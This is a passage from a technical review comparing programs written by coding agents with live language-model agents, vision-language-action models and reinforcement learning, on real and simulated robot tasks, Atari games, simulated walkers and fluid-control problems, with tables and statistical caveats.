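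It was slow, with successful trials averaging from 11.1 minutes for throwing to 50.8 minutes for folding a towel one end at a time. In one assembly run of 48.6 minutes, planning and reasoning took 68.2% of the time and robot motion 23.5%.

In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) measured the time between an observation and the next command. Over 74 tasks, the median was 31.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra and 0.11 seconds for the VLA π0.5. That ratio of nearly 300 overstates the difference in total time, because π0.5 sends one small action after each observation, while a single command from Astra can carry out a whole reach.

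Many simulators pause while a model thinks, which hides the delay. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes a simulated kitchen that kept running while the model thought. Astra watched an egg through the robot's camera and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but the burner went off about 90 seconds too late and the egg charred. On a real humanoid robot, the same model spent about 90% of each run deliberating, and a single manipulation trial took over an hour. Long runs also strain the hardware. On another robot, an overheated torso ended both attempts at collecting flowers.

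Better software can reduce the waiting. Jia and colleagues' faster variant sends several movements at once and returns control to the model if a measurement fails or the arm misses its target. It succeeded in 24 of 25 trials and cut the average time for assembling four pairs of parts from 37.2 to 7.6 minutes.

*SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026) compared a live agent with programs written beforehand on three barcode-scanning tasks. One model call of about 30 seconds produced a program for each task, and all three passed their test run. The live agent made about 30 calls per attempt and waited 40 minutes for the answers. It ran out of time in all 15 attempts. However, the programs could call a toolbox that coding agents had spent many hours developing, while the live agent worked from object positions and the robot's joint readings.

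### Frozen programs that failed on the robot

Jia and colleagues' comparison on physical hardware had the opposite result. They used ASPIRE, a system that debugs robot programs and saves useful repairs, to write programs in simulation. ASPIRE then revised the programs on the real robot before the researchers froze them.

| Task | Frozen program, simulated | Frozen program, real robot | Live agent, real robot |
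|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble two pairs of parts | 25 of 25 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Assemble four pairs of parts | 20 of 25 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Build a pyramid | 25 of 25 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

When the two-pair program worked, it took 2.9 minutes, compared with 9.2 for the live agent. Preparing it took about 62 minutes, so a reliable version would have made up that time after

$$\frac{62}{9.2 - 2.9} \approx 10$$

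runs. But the program failed more often than it worked, so there was little to gain from reusing it.

Jia and colleagues suggest that a fixed program adapts poorly when objects are in new places or an action has an unexpected result. In one live run, by contrast, a tube fell over when the gripper released it. The agent picked the tube up again at a 15-degree tilt, set it upright and backed away to check that it stayed there.

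### The development loop

*ACE-CaP-0*, released in November 2026, produced frozen programs that worked far more often. Its robot has two arms, a camera above the table and another camera on each wrist. For the main tests, the coding agent was Claude Opus 5.5. It starts with an instruction and the robot's functions for perception and movement, and writes a program that sets the order of the actions, the geometry and the details of each motion. It then chooses what to do next:

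- **Revise the code**, if the existing evidence already points to a fix.
- **Request a demonstration.** A person takes hold of the robot's arms and moves them through the task. The agent receives a video, the path of each arm and the joint angles at important moments, such as when the gripper is in position to catch the plastic wrapper around some bread.
- **Run a simulated experiment.** The agent builds or adapts a simulator to answer a specific question, such as which of two paths avoids an obstacle. It can simulate just one part of the task.
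- **Try the program on the robot**, for instance to find out whether the grasp at the end of the chosen path holds.

The agent can also request written advice. It doesn't have to use every option, and it can request a demonstration or a simulation before the first physical attempt.

A person may reset the scene at most ten times per task, not counting resets for demonstrations. The robot can make some attempts without a reset, so it may have practised well over ten times.

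After development, the team freezes the program, but it still reads the cameras, so it can calculate a new grasp if an object has moved.

### The charger experiments

The team compared six ways of developing a program that plugs a charger into a socket. They then tested each frozen program in 30 trials on the real robot. Both forms of demonstration came with written advice.

| Help during development | Successes in 30 trials | Development time | Output tokens |
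|---|---|---|---|
| Written advice on request | 18 (60%) | 5.9 hours | 0.86 million |
| Videos of human hands on request | 22 (73.3%) | 3.8 hours | 0.75 million |
| Robot demonstrations on request | 26 (86.7%) | 3.7 hours | 0.73 million |
| Robot demonstrations at the start | 16 (53.3%) | 7.2 hours | 1.16 million |
| Robot demonstrations and simulation, both on request | 30 (100%) | 2.6 hours | 1.09 million |
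| Demonstrations, then simulation only | 0 (0%) | 3.5 hours | 1.86 million |

A plausible reason that robot demonstrations help more than human videos is that the robot recordings include positions the agent can use directly in its code. A video of human hands shows the order of the actions, but the agent still has to work out how to do the same thing with a gripper and two arms.

Requesting a demonstration later may also make it more useful, because an agent that has just watched its program miss the socket can request help with that movement. If it got everything at the start, it would have to guess which details would matter.

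These explanations are not equally well supported. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that two equally good programs would differ at least as much as the ones tested. For 30 successes against 26, that probability is about 11% (two-sided), so the apparent benefit of adding simulation could easily be chance. For 26 against 16, it is about 1%, so the program developed with demonstrations on request was almost certainly better than the one developed with demonstrations given at the start.

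That still doesn't show that the timing of the demonstrations made it better, because each condition had only one development run. The run with 26 successes is also the reference point for all three of the team's comparisons (type of guidance, timing and simulation), so an unusually lucky or unlucky result in that run would distort all three.

One result suggests that such luck could have a large effect. The agent given demonstrations at the start had more information about the movements than the agent limited to written advice, but its program did slightly worse and took longer to develop. The chance to request corrections may explain the difference, but so would a bad run.

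### Why the simulated program couldn't pick up the plug

In the condition that scored 0%, the agent first received robot demonstrations and built a simulation of the workspace. It refined its program in simulation over ten rounds, running four copies of the scene in parallel. The team then transferred the program to the robot with no physical practice. The program failed while trying to grasp the plug, before attempting the insertion.

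The team points to two differences in the camera data. The simulated images were cleaner than real ones, and the simulated depth readings lacked the real sensor's blind regions at close range. As a wrist camera approaches the plug, depth readings may disappear just when the program needs them to position the gripper.

Some depth cameras record a missing reading as zero. A program that converts pixels and depth into positions, as the low-level CaP-X programs did, would place the plug at the camera unless it checked for the zero. Code that has run only in a simulator with complete depth readings may never have needed this check. The *ACE-CaP-0* program may have failed in a different way, because the team says only that the failure is "consistent with" a mismatch in the observations.

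All 30 failures could come from a single wrong assumption about the sensor, so they are strong evidence that this program didn't work but much weaker evidence about starting in simulation. Unlike the other agents, this one also couldn't correct its program after physical trials.

Hu and colleagues' coding agent also began in simulation. Without physical practice, its programs succeeded in only 2 of 30 trials on a real robot. The full SimEX method, which adds five physical trials per task (about ten minutes of robot time), succeeded in 26 of 30. After each physical trial, the agent replayed the run in simulation and corrected the simulator where its behaviour differed from the real robot's. It then tested several possible repairs to the program in simulation and chose one for the next trial. Starting in simulation can therefore work well if the agent is then able to correct both the program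 and the simulator.

Some practice on a real robot isn't always enough. ASPIRE's programs were also revised on the real robot in Jia and colleagues' experiments, but they still mostly failed.

### Eight tasks on the real robot

The ACE-CaP team developed one program for each of eight tasks, using demonstrations and simulation on request. The frozen programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials (92.1%).

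| Task | Successes in 30 trials | Failures | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in a charger | 30 | 0 | 1.65 min |
| Gather scattered chicken pieces onto a plate | 29 | 1 | 1.12 min |
| Nest several cups | 28 | 2 | 1.58 min |
| Turn a parcel to a given orientation | 28 | 2 | 0.97 min |
| Hold a bottle and remove its cap | 27 | 3 | 2.23 min |
| Put flower stems in a vase | 27 | 3 | 1.37 min |
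| Put a pair of shoes in a box | 27 | 3 | 2.27 min |
| Pack bags of bread in a box | 25 | 5 | 1.93 min |

The differences between tasks are about as large as chance would produce if every program had the same true success rate, so the table doesn't show which tasks are hardest. The team doesn't report what caused the 19 failures.

The charger result matches the best condition in the earlier study in both successes and output tokens, so it probably comes from the same program. Since the team had already seen that result when it chose this method, the other seven tasks are a fairer test. On those tasks, the programs succeeded in 191 of 210 trials (91%).

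These programs are much faster than the live agents described above, although the tasks differ. The closest overlap is with *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, where GPT-6 Astra controlled several robots live. On a two-armed robot from the same manufacturer, it stacked cups and put a flower in a vase. On three single-arm robots, it failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug, and some attempts ended when contact with the socket triggered a protective stop.

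The frozen charger program did far better than Astra, but it had 2.6 hours of development with demonstrations, simulation and physical practice. Astra had no demonstrations and no practice at the task. The robots and plugs also differed. Preparation probably explains more of the gap than freezing the program does, since a live agent could use the same demonstrations and notes.

No learned policy was tested on the eight tasks, so the 92.1% doesn't show whether code works better than a neural network on them. A useful comparison would be to train a network on the same demonstrations and give it the same amount of robot time.

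It is also unclear how much the scenes varied. The charger trials shared a set of starting conditions, but the team doesn't say how far the plug or socket moved between trials, and it gives no ranges for the other tasks. Jia and colleagues placed objects at random within the robot's reach, which may partly explain why their frozen programs succeeded in only 3 of 25 real trials. If a bottle always starts within a centimetre of the same place, a program can rely heavily on positions copied from a demonstration. Moving each object by measured distances would show how far the ACE-CaP-0 programs can adjust.

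## Game-playing and simulated-walking programs compared with reinforcement learning

Video games and simulated walking allow a more direct comparison between programs and trained networks than the ACE-CaP-0 tasks do, because researchers have published reinforcement learning scores for the same games and walkers for years. *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Jiayi Weng, 2026) describes the broadest attempt so far. Weng maintains EnvPool, a software library that runs game environments, and wanted to check that the games still behaved correctly. Running a neural network for every check took too much computation, so he asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with GPT-5.4, to write players as ordinary programs.

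Weng first asked Codex only for a strategy that solves the game Breakout, and the results were mediocre. Codex did much better when he asked it to keep up a cycle of work: find out what each button does, write code that locates the objects, play full games, log every trial, study the replays, fix the fault and simplify the program. He calls this process heuristic learning.

### Breakout, from 387 points to the maximum

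In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Clearing one wall earns 432 points, and the game has two, so the highest possible score is 864.

Codex first found the ball, paddle and bricks by their colours. It then searched the console's 128 bytes of memory for values that changed along with them, and the program read positions from there. While the ball falls, the program predicts where it will land:

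$$x_{\text{land}} = x + v_x\,\frac{y_{\text{paddle}} - y}{v_y}.$$

A ball 60 pixels above the paddle that moves 3 pixels down and 2 pixels right per step will land in 20 steps, 40 pixels to the right. If that point lies beyond a wall, the program reflects it back into the playing area.

The first version scored 99, and a later one reached 387. That version could return the ball indefinitely, but the ball had settled into a repeating path that no longer touched any bricks. Codex found this by inspecting the video and the last few dozen steps of the log. It changed the program so that after 1,024 steps without a point, the paddle aims off-centre, first by 12 pixels to each side in turn, then by 6. The ball then leaves the paddle at a new angle and escapes the loop, which raised the score to 507.

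The program next failed on fast balls that had already dropped to the paddle's level. It aimed for where the ball would be six steps later, which sent the paddle too far. Codex shortened the lookahead to three steps for balls falling at least 3 pixels per step, and the score jumped to 839.

Near the end of the game, the deliberate off-centre aim became a problem, because it pulled the paddle out of place when only a few bricks were left. Codex made the offset shrink as the ball came closer. In simplified form:

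```python
offset = 0
if steps_without_points >= 1024:
    offset = current_value_in_cycle(12, -12, 6, -6)
if score >= 432:                                  # first wall cleared
    offset = offset * min(1, steps_to_paddle / 8)
target = landing_point + offset
```

A 12-pixel offset becomes 6 pixels when the ball is four steps away. Codex also added a 2-pixel correction for the delay between a command and the paddle's movement. The program then scored 864 in each of three games. Some of the last 25 points may have come from extra time, because Weng's commands for reproducing the scores stop the earlier versions after 27,000 steps and the final one after 108,000.

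Codex later replaced the memory readings with positions taken from the screen image. This version scored 864 after seven games and 14,504 steps. Weng warns against treating this as the amount of play needed to learn Breakout from images, since Codex had already worked out the strategy with the memory version.

### A walker that plans ahead

Ant is a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints. It earns points mainly for moving forward, with a bonus at each step for staying upright. Codex began with a rhythmic gait, in which each joint follows a wave and the left and right legs move in opposite phase. Leaving out the corrections for balance, the command to joint $j$ is

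$$a_j = K\big(b_j + A_j \sin\phi_j - q_j\big),$$

where $q_j$ is the joint's current angle, $\phi_j$ is its place in the cycle, and $b_j$ and $A_j$ set the middle and size of the swing. The further a joint is from its target angle, the harder the motor pushes. This gait averaged 2,292 points. Steering corrections and a more complicated wave brought it to 3,162.

Further tuning of the gait didn't reliably help, so Codex added look-ahead planning. At every step, the program now does the following:

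1. It calculates the command that the gait would give.
2. It makes up several dozen random sequences of small corrections to the next few commands.
3. It tries each sequence in its own copy of the simulator and scores the result.
4. It carries out only the first correction of the best sequence, then plans again from the robot's new position, starting from what is left of the old plan.

| Version of the program | Average score | Steps used so far |
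|---|---|---|
| Rhythmic gait | 2,292 | 5,000 |
| With steering corrections | 2,858 | 20,000 |
| With a more complicated wave | 3,162 | 50,000 |
| Planning 8 steps ahead, 48 sequences | 3,965 | 67,000 |
| Starting from the previous plan | 5,165 | 85,000 |
| Faster gait, larger corrections | 5,759 | 95,000 |
| Gait that adapts to speed | 6,146 (one game) | 106,300 |

Weng ran the final program five times, and it averaged 6,006, with a best score of 6,146. A similar program for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, averaged 11,837. He says both scores are in the usual range for deep reinforcement learning, but he gives no result for a network trained under the same conditions.

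The last column doesn't include the steps simulated during planning. A five-game evaluation added 5,000 steps to the count, but trying 48 sequences of 8 steps at each of those steps takes about 1.9 million simulated steps in total.

Other researchers got much lower scores from programs on Ant. In *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026), a language model chose the quantities the controller used, and a random search set the weights. The controller scored 1,004. *EvoPolicyGym* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 128 practice games and then tested their programs on hidden starting conditions. The best program scored 990. Ant usually gives one point per step for staying upright, so a robot that stood still for a full 1,000-step game would score about as well.

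Weng's gait scored three times as much before he added any planning, so planning can't explain the whole gap. One possible reason is that Weng kept trying to raise his score on one task and published the result, while the other two teams ran a fixed procedure on many tasks. Having a copy of the simulator isn't enough for a high score either, since a planner that used the true simulator but had no gait to start from scored 1,305 in the results that Ahmed and colleagues cite.

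### All 57 Atari games

Breakout and Ant may have been unusually favorable choices, so Weng ran the same procedure on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. Codex played each game three times from screen images and three times from console memory, for a total of $57 \times 2 \times 3 = 342$ runs. No person gave hints during the runs. The instructions prohibited training a neural network or reading the game's source code, and each run was limited to 20 million frames.

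Scores in different games have different scales, so researchers convert them to a human-normalised score. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) gives the formula

$$\text{HNS} = \frac{A - R}{\lvert H - R\rvert},$$

where $A$ is the agent's score, $R$ that of random play and $H$ that of a professional human tester. For Breakout, *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists 1.7 points for random play and 30.5 for the human. A perfect 864 therefore converts to $862.3 / 28.8 \approx 30$, or thirty times the human level. A few games like this would dominate an average, so Weng reports the median game.

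| Median human-normalised score | Codex's programs | OpenAI's PPO2 | CleanRL's PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| From images, about 10 million steps | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| From memory, about 10 million steps | 0.59 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Better input type for each game | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Best single run for each game | 1.18 | not given | not given |

PPO2 and CleanRL's PPO are two widely used versions of the algorithm that trains Eureka's policies. After about 10 million steps (9.7 million for the programs), the median program was slightly behind both. At 1 million steps, the programs had reached 0.32 from images and 0.26 from memory, well above the PPO curves. The baselines' figures differ by 0.06 to 0.08 between the first and third rows, so small gaps in this table depend on how one summarises the runs.

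The 1.18 comes from picking the best of six runs for every game, which raises the score even if the method is no better. Suppose the runs on a typical game averaged 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The best of six would average about

$$0.8 + 1.27 \times 0.3 \approx 1.18,$$

because the largest of six draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. A fair comparison would also take the best of six PPO runs.

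Results varied widely between games, which the median does not show. The programs were relatively strong in Asterix, James Bond, Centipede, Bowling, Skiing and Tennis. PPO did far better than the programs in Atlantis, Video Pinball, Up'n Down, Assault, Road Runner and Star Gunner. Both did much better than the human tester in Breakout, Krull, Double Dunk, Boxing and Demon Attack.

Programs may do better than reinforcement learning in games where points are rare. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) trained PPO for 100 million frames on each of 14 other games. PPO failed at a dodgeball game that requires the player to pick up a ball, throw it and hit a moving target, because random button presses almost never lead to a first point. The competing programs were written in a language that already had terms for the ball and the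 target.

### A fixed route through Montezuma's Revenge

Rewards are also rare in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must get past ladders, gaps and enemies to reach a key before scoring any points. In an earlier attempt, Codex searched through sequences of game states and got closer to the key but never scored. In the large batch, one run scored 400 points with a program that plays a fixed list of 86 moves, each lasting several steps, without reacting to the screen.

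The list works because the same button presses from the same start always produce the same result. Researchers often remove this predictability with "sticky actions". *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) describes these as a setting that sometimes repeats the agent's previous action in place of the new one, typically with probability 0.25. If the route needs 85 button changes, the chance that all of them happen on time is $0.75^{85}$, or about one in 40 billion. Some delays would do no harm, but jumps in this game depend on precise timing.

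Weng calls this a boundary case and doesn't claim that the program can play Montezuma's Revenge in general. He thinks such games need programs that can search, record their progress and return to a plan after a mistake.

### How fair the comparison is

Weng turned sticky actions off for all 342 runs. PPO baselines often come from games without them too, so this doesn't necessarily favour the programs in every comparison. But the runs don't show how many of the programs depend on exact timing, as the Montezuma route does. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) ran PPO on the same 57 games for 10 million steps with sticky actions on, so a stricter test is practical.

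A "step" may not mean the same thing for Weng's programs and the PPO baselines. The programs chose an action every frame, while PPO agents usually hold each action for four frames. If the baselines did so, their 10 million steps covered about 40 million frames of play, four times as many as the programs had, but the programs could react four times as often.

The look-ahead planning in Ant is a bigger advantage, because a trained PPO network chooses actions without using a simulator. The planning also runs in an exact copy of the test environment, which avoids the mismatch between simulator and reality that is unavoidable with physical robots.

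Weng also counts only the agent's interaction with the game, and acknowledges that this leaves out the computing GPT-5.4 needed to read logs, watch videos and write code. The model's training data probably included a great deal about Atari games, whereas PPO starts with no knowledge of them. His results are therefore good evidence that a coding agent needs little interaction with a game to write a program that plays it decently, but they don't show that the whole process takes less computing.

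### Tests by other teams

Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025) tried a similar idea a year earlier with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*. Their programs scored the maximum of 21 in Pong, against 19 for PPO. They scored 353 in Breakout against PPO's 443, and 1,200 in Space Invaders against 939. Training the programs took 36 to 91 minutes, compared with 2.4 to 5.7 hours for PPO. The time saving depends on the baseline, since a faster set-up with 32 parallel games can train a network to about 450 points in Breakout in 33 minutes.

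The researchers also gave the model more help than Weng did. Separate software supplied the position and speed of every object. People wrote the outline of each program, and for Breakout they explained the benefit of tunnelling through the wall. The model received written advice that changed with the program's score. In Pong, the program got stuck at 7 points when its feedback came only from short stretches of play.

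Ahmed and colleagues compared programs with PPO on six Atari games, again with object positions supplied. Programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, beat PPO trained for 20 million steps on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby. PPO won on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. Most of the programs needed fewer than 60,000 steps, but each program's score comes from its best game in a run of 20, which overstates how well it usually plays. Asterix is among the programs' stronger games in both this study and Weng's.

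*Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) is the best-controlled test of Weng's method, although it doesn't involve games. In its 13 simulated tasks, a controller adjusts jets, heaters or other devices to steady a flow of fluid. Coding agents and reinforcement learning had the same number of simulator steps, and the researchers banned planning in a copy of the simulator. The best program beat the best of three learning algorithms on eight tasks, tied on two and lost on three. Codex with GPT-5.5 cost an average of $11.90 per task.

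One of these programs uses jets to control waves in a thin film of liquid running down a surface. The sensors are upstream of the jets, so reacting at once would push on the wrong part of the wave. The program instead measures the shape of the incoming wave and waits 11 steps before acting, which is roughly how long the wave takes to reach the jets.

These tasks suit short formulas because their measurements are compact and engineers understand their physics well. But the result shows that programs can match reinforcement learning without extra simulator steps or look-ahead planning.

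### AutoHarness, where code plays against larger models

A program can also replace a language model that would otherwise choose every move. In a chess competition between language models, 78% of the losses by Google's small model Gemini 2.5 Flash came from illegal moves. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had the same model write code that checks its moves and makes it try again after an illegal one. The resulting code identified legal moves without error in test games for all 145 text games they tried. With this code, the small model beat the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56% of two-player games and lost 38%.

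The Google DeepMind team then had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the entire policy for 16 one-player games, so that no language model was involved during play. The search gives each version of a program the value

$$H = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{after an illegal move} \\ 0.5 + 0.5\,r & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the game's reward, from 0 to 1. A program that follows the rules but achieves nothing still gets 0.5, so the search tends to fix illegal moves first. To decide which version to revise next, the search draws a random number for each one, centred on its results so far, and picks the highest. Good versions win most of the draws, but versions with few trials get an occasional chance. A search took 89 revisions on average.

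The Minesweeper program opens near the middle of the board and then looks for squares that must be safe. For example, if one number means that exactly one of squares A and B has a mine, and another means that exactly one of A, B and C does, then C is safe. When no square is certain, the program opens the one with the lowest estimated risk. One of its estimates assumes that the board has 10 mines, so that estimate would be wrong on a board with a different number.

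The programs averaged 0.870 over the 16 games, compared with 0.707 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.844 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. The lead over GPT-5.2 is weak evidence that the programs play better, because GPT-5.2 played each game only five times. GPT-5.2 also scored higher than the programs in five games, tied in eight and scored lower in only three.

| Game | Program | GPT-5.2, extended reasoning |
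|---|---|---|
| Peg Jump | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Fifteen Puzzle | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 2048 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Minesweeper | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Bandit | 0.46 | 1.00 |

The three games the programs won are puzzles that reward long, exact calculation. In Peg Jump, 22% of GPT-5.2's moves were illegal. The largest loss was in Bandit, where the player has to find the best of several options by trying them out.

Running GPT-5.2 with and without extended reasoning cost about $640, while the finished programs cost almost nothing to run. Lou and colleagues don't give the cost of writing the programs. They left two-player games out of this experiment because a good player has to anticipate the opponent, which usually requires a program that can simulate the game and search ahead.

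### Can coding agents keep rule systems in order?

Weng's larger claim is that coding agents may make it worth keeping rules that were once not worth maintaining. Engineers built rule-based "expert systems" long before modern neural networks, and he thinks such systems failed mainly because they were too hard for people to maintain. Someone adds a rule for one case and breaks another, then adds an exception, and eventually everyone is afraid to delete anything. A coding agent can reread the whole program, rerun old tests and rewrite the rules far more easily than people can.

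Weng also sees this as a partial answer to "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. An agent can check a program's old skills after every change, using tests and recorded games for each one. Weng argues that this works only if the agent regularly combines its many small fixes into simpler rules. Otherwise the parts of the program come to depend on one another in more ways than the agent can track. He would rather maintain 500 well-separated lines with good tests than 80 lines that all affect one another.

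None of his experiments tests the long-term part of this claim, because each program played one unchanging game. Evidence from other projects is mixed. In the Atari tests by Ahmed and colleagues, every revision ran without crashing, but 72% of games scored below the best program found so far, and 28% scored more than a quarter below the previous game. The method still worked because it kept the best version. RHO's grocery program, which has many special cases for particular products, is a clearer example of what Weng warns about.

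*Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested heuristic learning on 12 games from a student programming contest at Tsinghua University. The contest introduces a new game every year, so agents are less likely to know a good strategy in advance. The agents' programs played against 1,920 archived contest programs. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, took first place in six games, and no agent took first place in the other six. Agents took first place in five of the six games with the shortest rules but only one of the six with the longest.

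Tripling the practice budget for one model, GLM-5.3, on four games where it had done poorly helped little. Its best program stayed the same in two of them and moved up a few places in the others. On a game called Dorado, however, the same model climbed from 41st place to 2nd. Changes to its defence and especially its mining brought it to 14th, and spending its gold on two strong heroes then lifted it to 3rd. It also tried a team of four heroes, fell to 46th, and went back to its best version. Keeping old versions let it undo bad changes, but the stalled games suggest that an agent can stop finding useful changes long before it has used its budget.

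Weng warns that a new rule can still break an old skill, that a program can score well by exploiting a narrow test, and that misleading notes can keep sending the agent in the wrong direction. He also doubts that code can handle complex perception, and can't imagine an agent solving ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, in pure Python without a neural network. For robots, he expects small networks to handle perception while programs handle rules, safety limits and recovery from mistakes.

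## Where neural policies do better, and systems that join the two

The evidence is mixed on whether programs generalise better than networks to situations that differ from practice, as supporters of code policies often claim. VLAs collapse when objects swap places, which seems to support the claim. But RHO's grocery program also failed when the groceries moved, and some of the older evidence for the claim has not held up.

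### Do programs generalise better?

*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri et al., 2025) re-examined four papers from 2018 to 2021 in which programs had handled new problems that neural networks had not. Those programs came from automatic search, mostly in small special-purpose languages, not from language models.

Two of the papers used TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The networks learned to drive on one track and then crashed on others, while the programs finished. The reward at each moment was

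$$r = \beta V\cos\theta - \lvert V\sin\theta\rvert - V\lvert d\rvert,$$

where $V$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ the angle between the car and the track, and $d$ the distance from the centre line. The original papers set $\beta$ to 1. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that this taught the networks to drive too fast for sharper turns, so they trained new ones with $\beta = 0.5$. This halves the payment for speed but leaves the penalties unchanged. Suppose the car points 10 degrees off course with $d = 0.4$. The original reward is then $0.41V$, so going faster earns more. The cautious reward is $-0.08V$, so going faster costs more.

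Lap times in the table are in minutes and seconds. Brackets show how many of the cautious networks finished on the new tracks, out of those that had learned to complete the training track.

| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 (new) | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (10 of 13) |
| E-Road (new) | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (9 of 13) |
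| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 (new) | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (4 of 4) |
| Ruudskogen (new) | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (4 of 4) |

So a network can generalise here, but training it is unreliable. Only 13 of 30 networks learned G-Track-1, and only 4 of 15 learned Aalborg. On G-Track-1 and its two test tracks, the programs were faster than the cautious networks and all three programs still finished, so low speed can't fully explain the programs' success.

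In Karel, a grid world, the difference came partly from what each policy could observe. The programs sensed only adjacent cells, while one of the original networks observed the whole grid and scored almost nothing when the grid grew from at most 12 × 12 cells to 100 × 100. Another network had the same narrow view as the programs, but its built-in memory made it harder to train, and it also did poorly on the large grids. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simpler network the narrow view plus its own last action, which let it distinguish going up a staircase from going down when both looked the same. This network scored perfectly on four of five tasks on the large grids, while the programs did so on two.

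The third test is less favourable to networks. A car had to leave a parking space tighter than any in training. Networks succeeded from 86% of training positions but only 18% of test positions, while programs succeeded from 26% and 16%. Two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test positions, and none of the 15 networks did.

Rajabpour and colleagues argue that these benchmarks fail to test whether programs have an advantage, because none requires a structure that networks struggle to learn, such as a stack or a queue. Their example is a maze with few walls, where following the right-hand wall no longer works. Breadth-first search solves it by keeping a queue of cells to explore, nearest first. The queue grows with the maze, whereas a recurrent network has a fixed-size memory. The language model Qwen 2.5-Coder wrote this algorithm after 21 rounds of revision. The program, developed on mazes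 of 20 × 20 cells, solved mazes of 100 × 100. The networks averaged about 0.1 out of 1 at both sizes. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because breadth-first search jumps between distant cells, which a robot walking through the maze can't do.

### What VLAs can do in 2026

VLAs are very good at familiar tasks. *Harness VLA* reports that a version of π0.5 that the RLinf project trained on LIBERO succeeded in 95.3% of 400 trials on the standard benchmark. VLAs also respond in a fraction of a second, while a live agent can take half a minute.

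Neural policies have improved a lot under changed positions and instructions since the original π0.5, which averages about 13% on the six LIBERO-PRO combinations from the CaP-X comparison. *CaAP* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists newer results of 31.1% for a VLA called PRTS and 43.6% for one called Continuous Reasoning. The RLinf version of π0.5 scores 56.2% over 600 trials. It has the same architecture as the original, so most of its improvement probably comes from training.

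Long household tasks remain difficult. RoboCasa365 is a simulated kitchen benchmark with single-step tasks, such as operating one appliance, and tasks that combine several steps. The VLA RLDX-1 succeeded in 54 of 90 single-step trials (60%). On multi-step tasks, it succeeded in 17 of 80 trials for task types included in its training and 4 of 80 for types that weren't. Errors compound over several steps, so three independent steps that each succeed 60% of the time would all succeed only about 22% of the time.

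Coding agents are not clearly worse at such tasks. In *Robo Harness* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a language model given kitchen tools and task-specific skills succeeded in 48% of 50 RoboCasa365 trials, or 62% with no limit on turns. On BEHAVIOR, a benchmark of 100 simulated household tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 45.7% with one attempt per task. Qu and colleagues also had robots pick up 100 differently shaped objects, many of which allow only one good grip. The VLAs scored no higher than the coding agents, despite training on more robot data.

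### Why some movements are hard to write down

The case for networks is strongest when the robot has to stay in contact with something that moves or resists. Opening a door is a simple example. The handle follows a circle around the hinge, so a program can calculate the path if it knows where the hinge is. Suppose the handle is 40 cm from the hinge, and the program places the hinge 2 cm too close to it. The program then moves the gripper in a circle of radius 38 cm around the wrong point. After a quarter turn, the gripper's target is

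$$\sqrt{38^2 + 2^2} \approx 38.1 \text{ cm}$$

from the real hinge, but the handle can only be at 40 cm. If the arm pulls towards its target with 1,000 newtons per metre of error, it tugs on the handle with nearly 20 newtons, about the weight of 2 kg. The grip may slip. A more careful program would measure the force, give way and correct its estimate of the hinge, but someone has to write each of those responses. A network trained on many successful openings can learn the corrections without anyone describing them.

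Cloth is harder for a program to handle than a rigid block, because the program has little information to calculate with. Six numbers describe the block's position and orientation, but a towel can crease and fold in countless ways, and part of it is usually hidden.

Programs can still succeed at tasks that involve contact. The frozen ACE-CaP-0 program plugged in a charger 30 times out of 30. *RoboTwin 2.0* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader comparison across 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. The language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs for the tasks, while the VLA π0 trained on 50 demonstrations per task, generated by a separate set of "expert programs". The table gives success rates in percent for some of the tasks.

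| Task | DeepSeek's program | Expert program | π0, tidy scene | π0, varied scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 100 | 98 | 42 | 1 |
| Put a mouse on a pad | 100 | 99 | 7 | 1 |
| Put blocks in order of size | 80 | 96 | 7 | 1 |
| Open a laptop | 0 | 82 | 85 | 46 |
| Open a microwave | 0 | 96 | 80 | 50 |
| Hand over a microphone | 0 | 87 | 98 | 13 |
| Average of all tasks | 43 | 79 | 46 | 16 |

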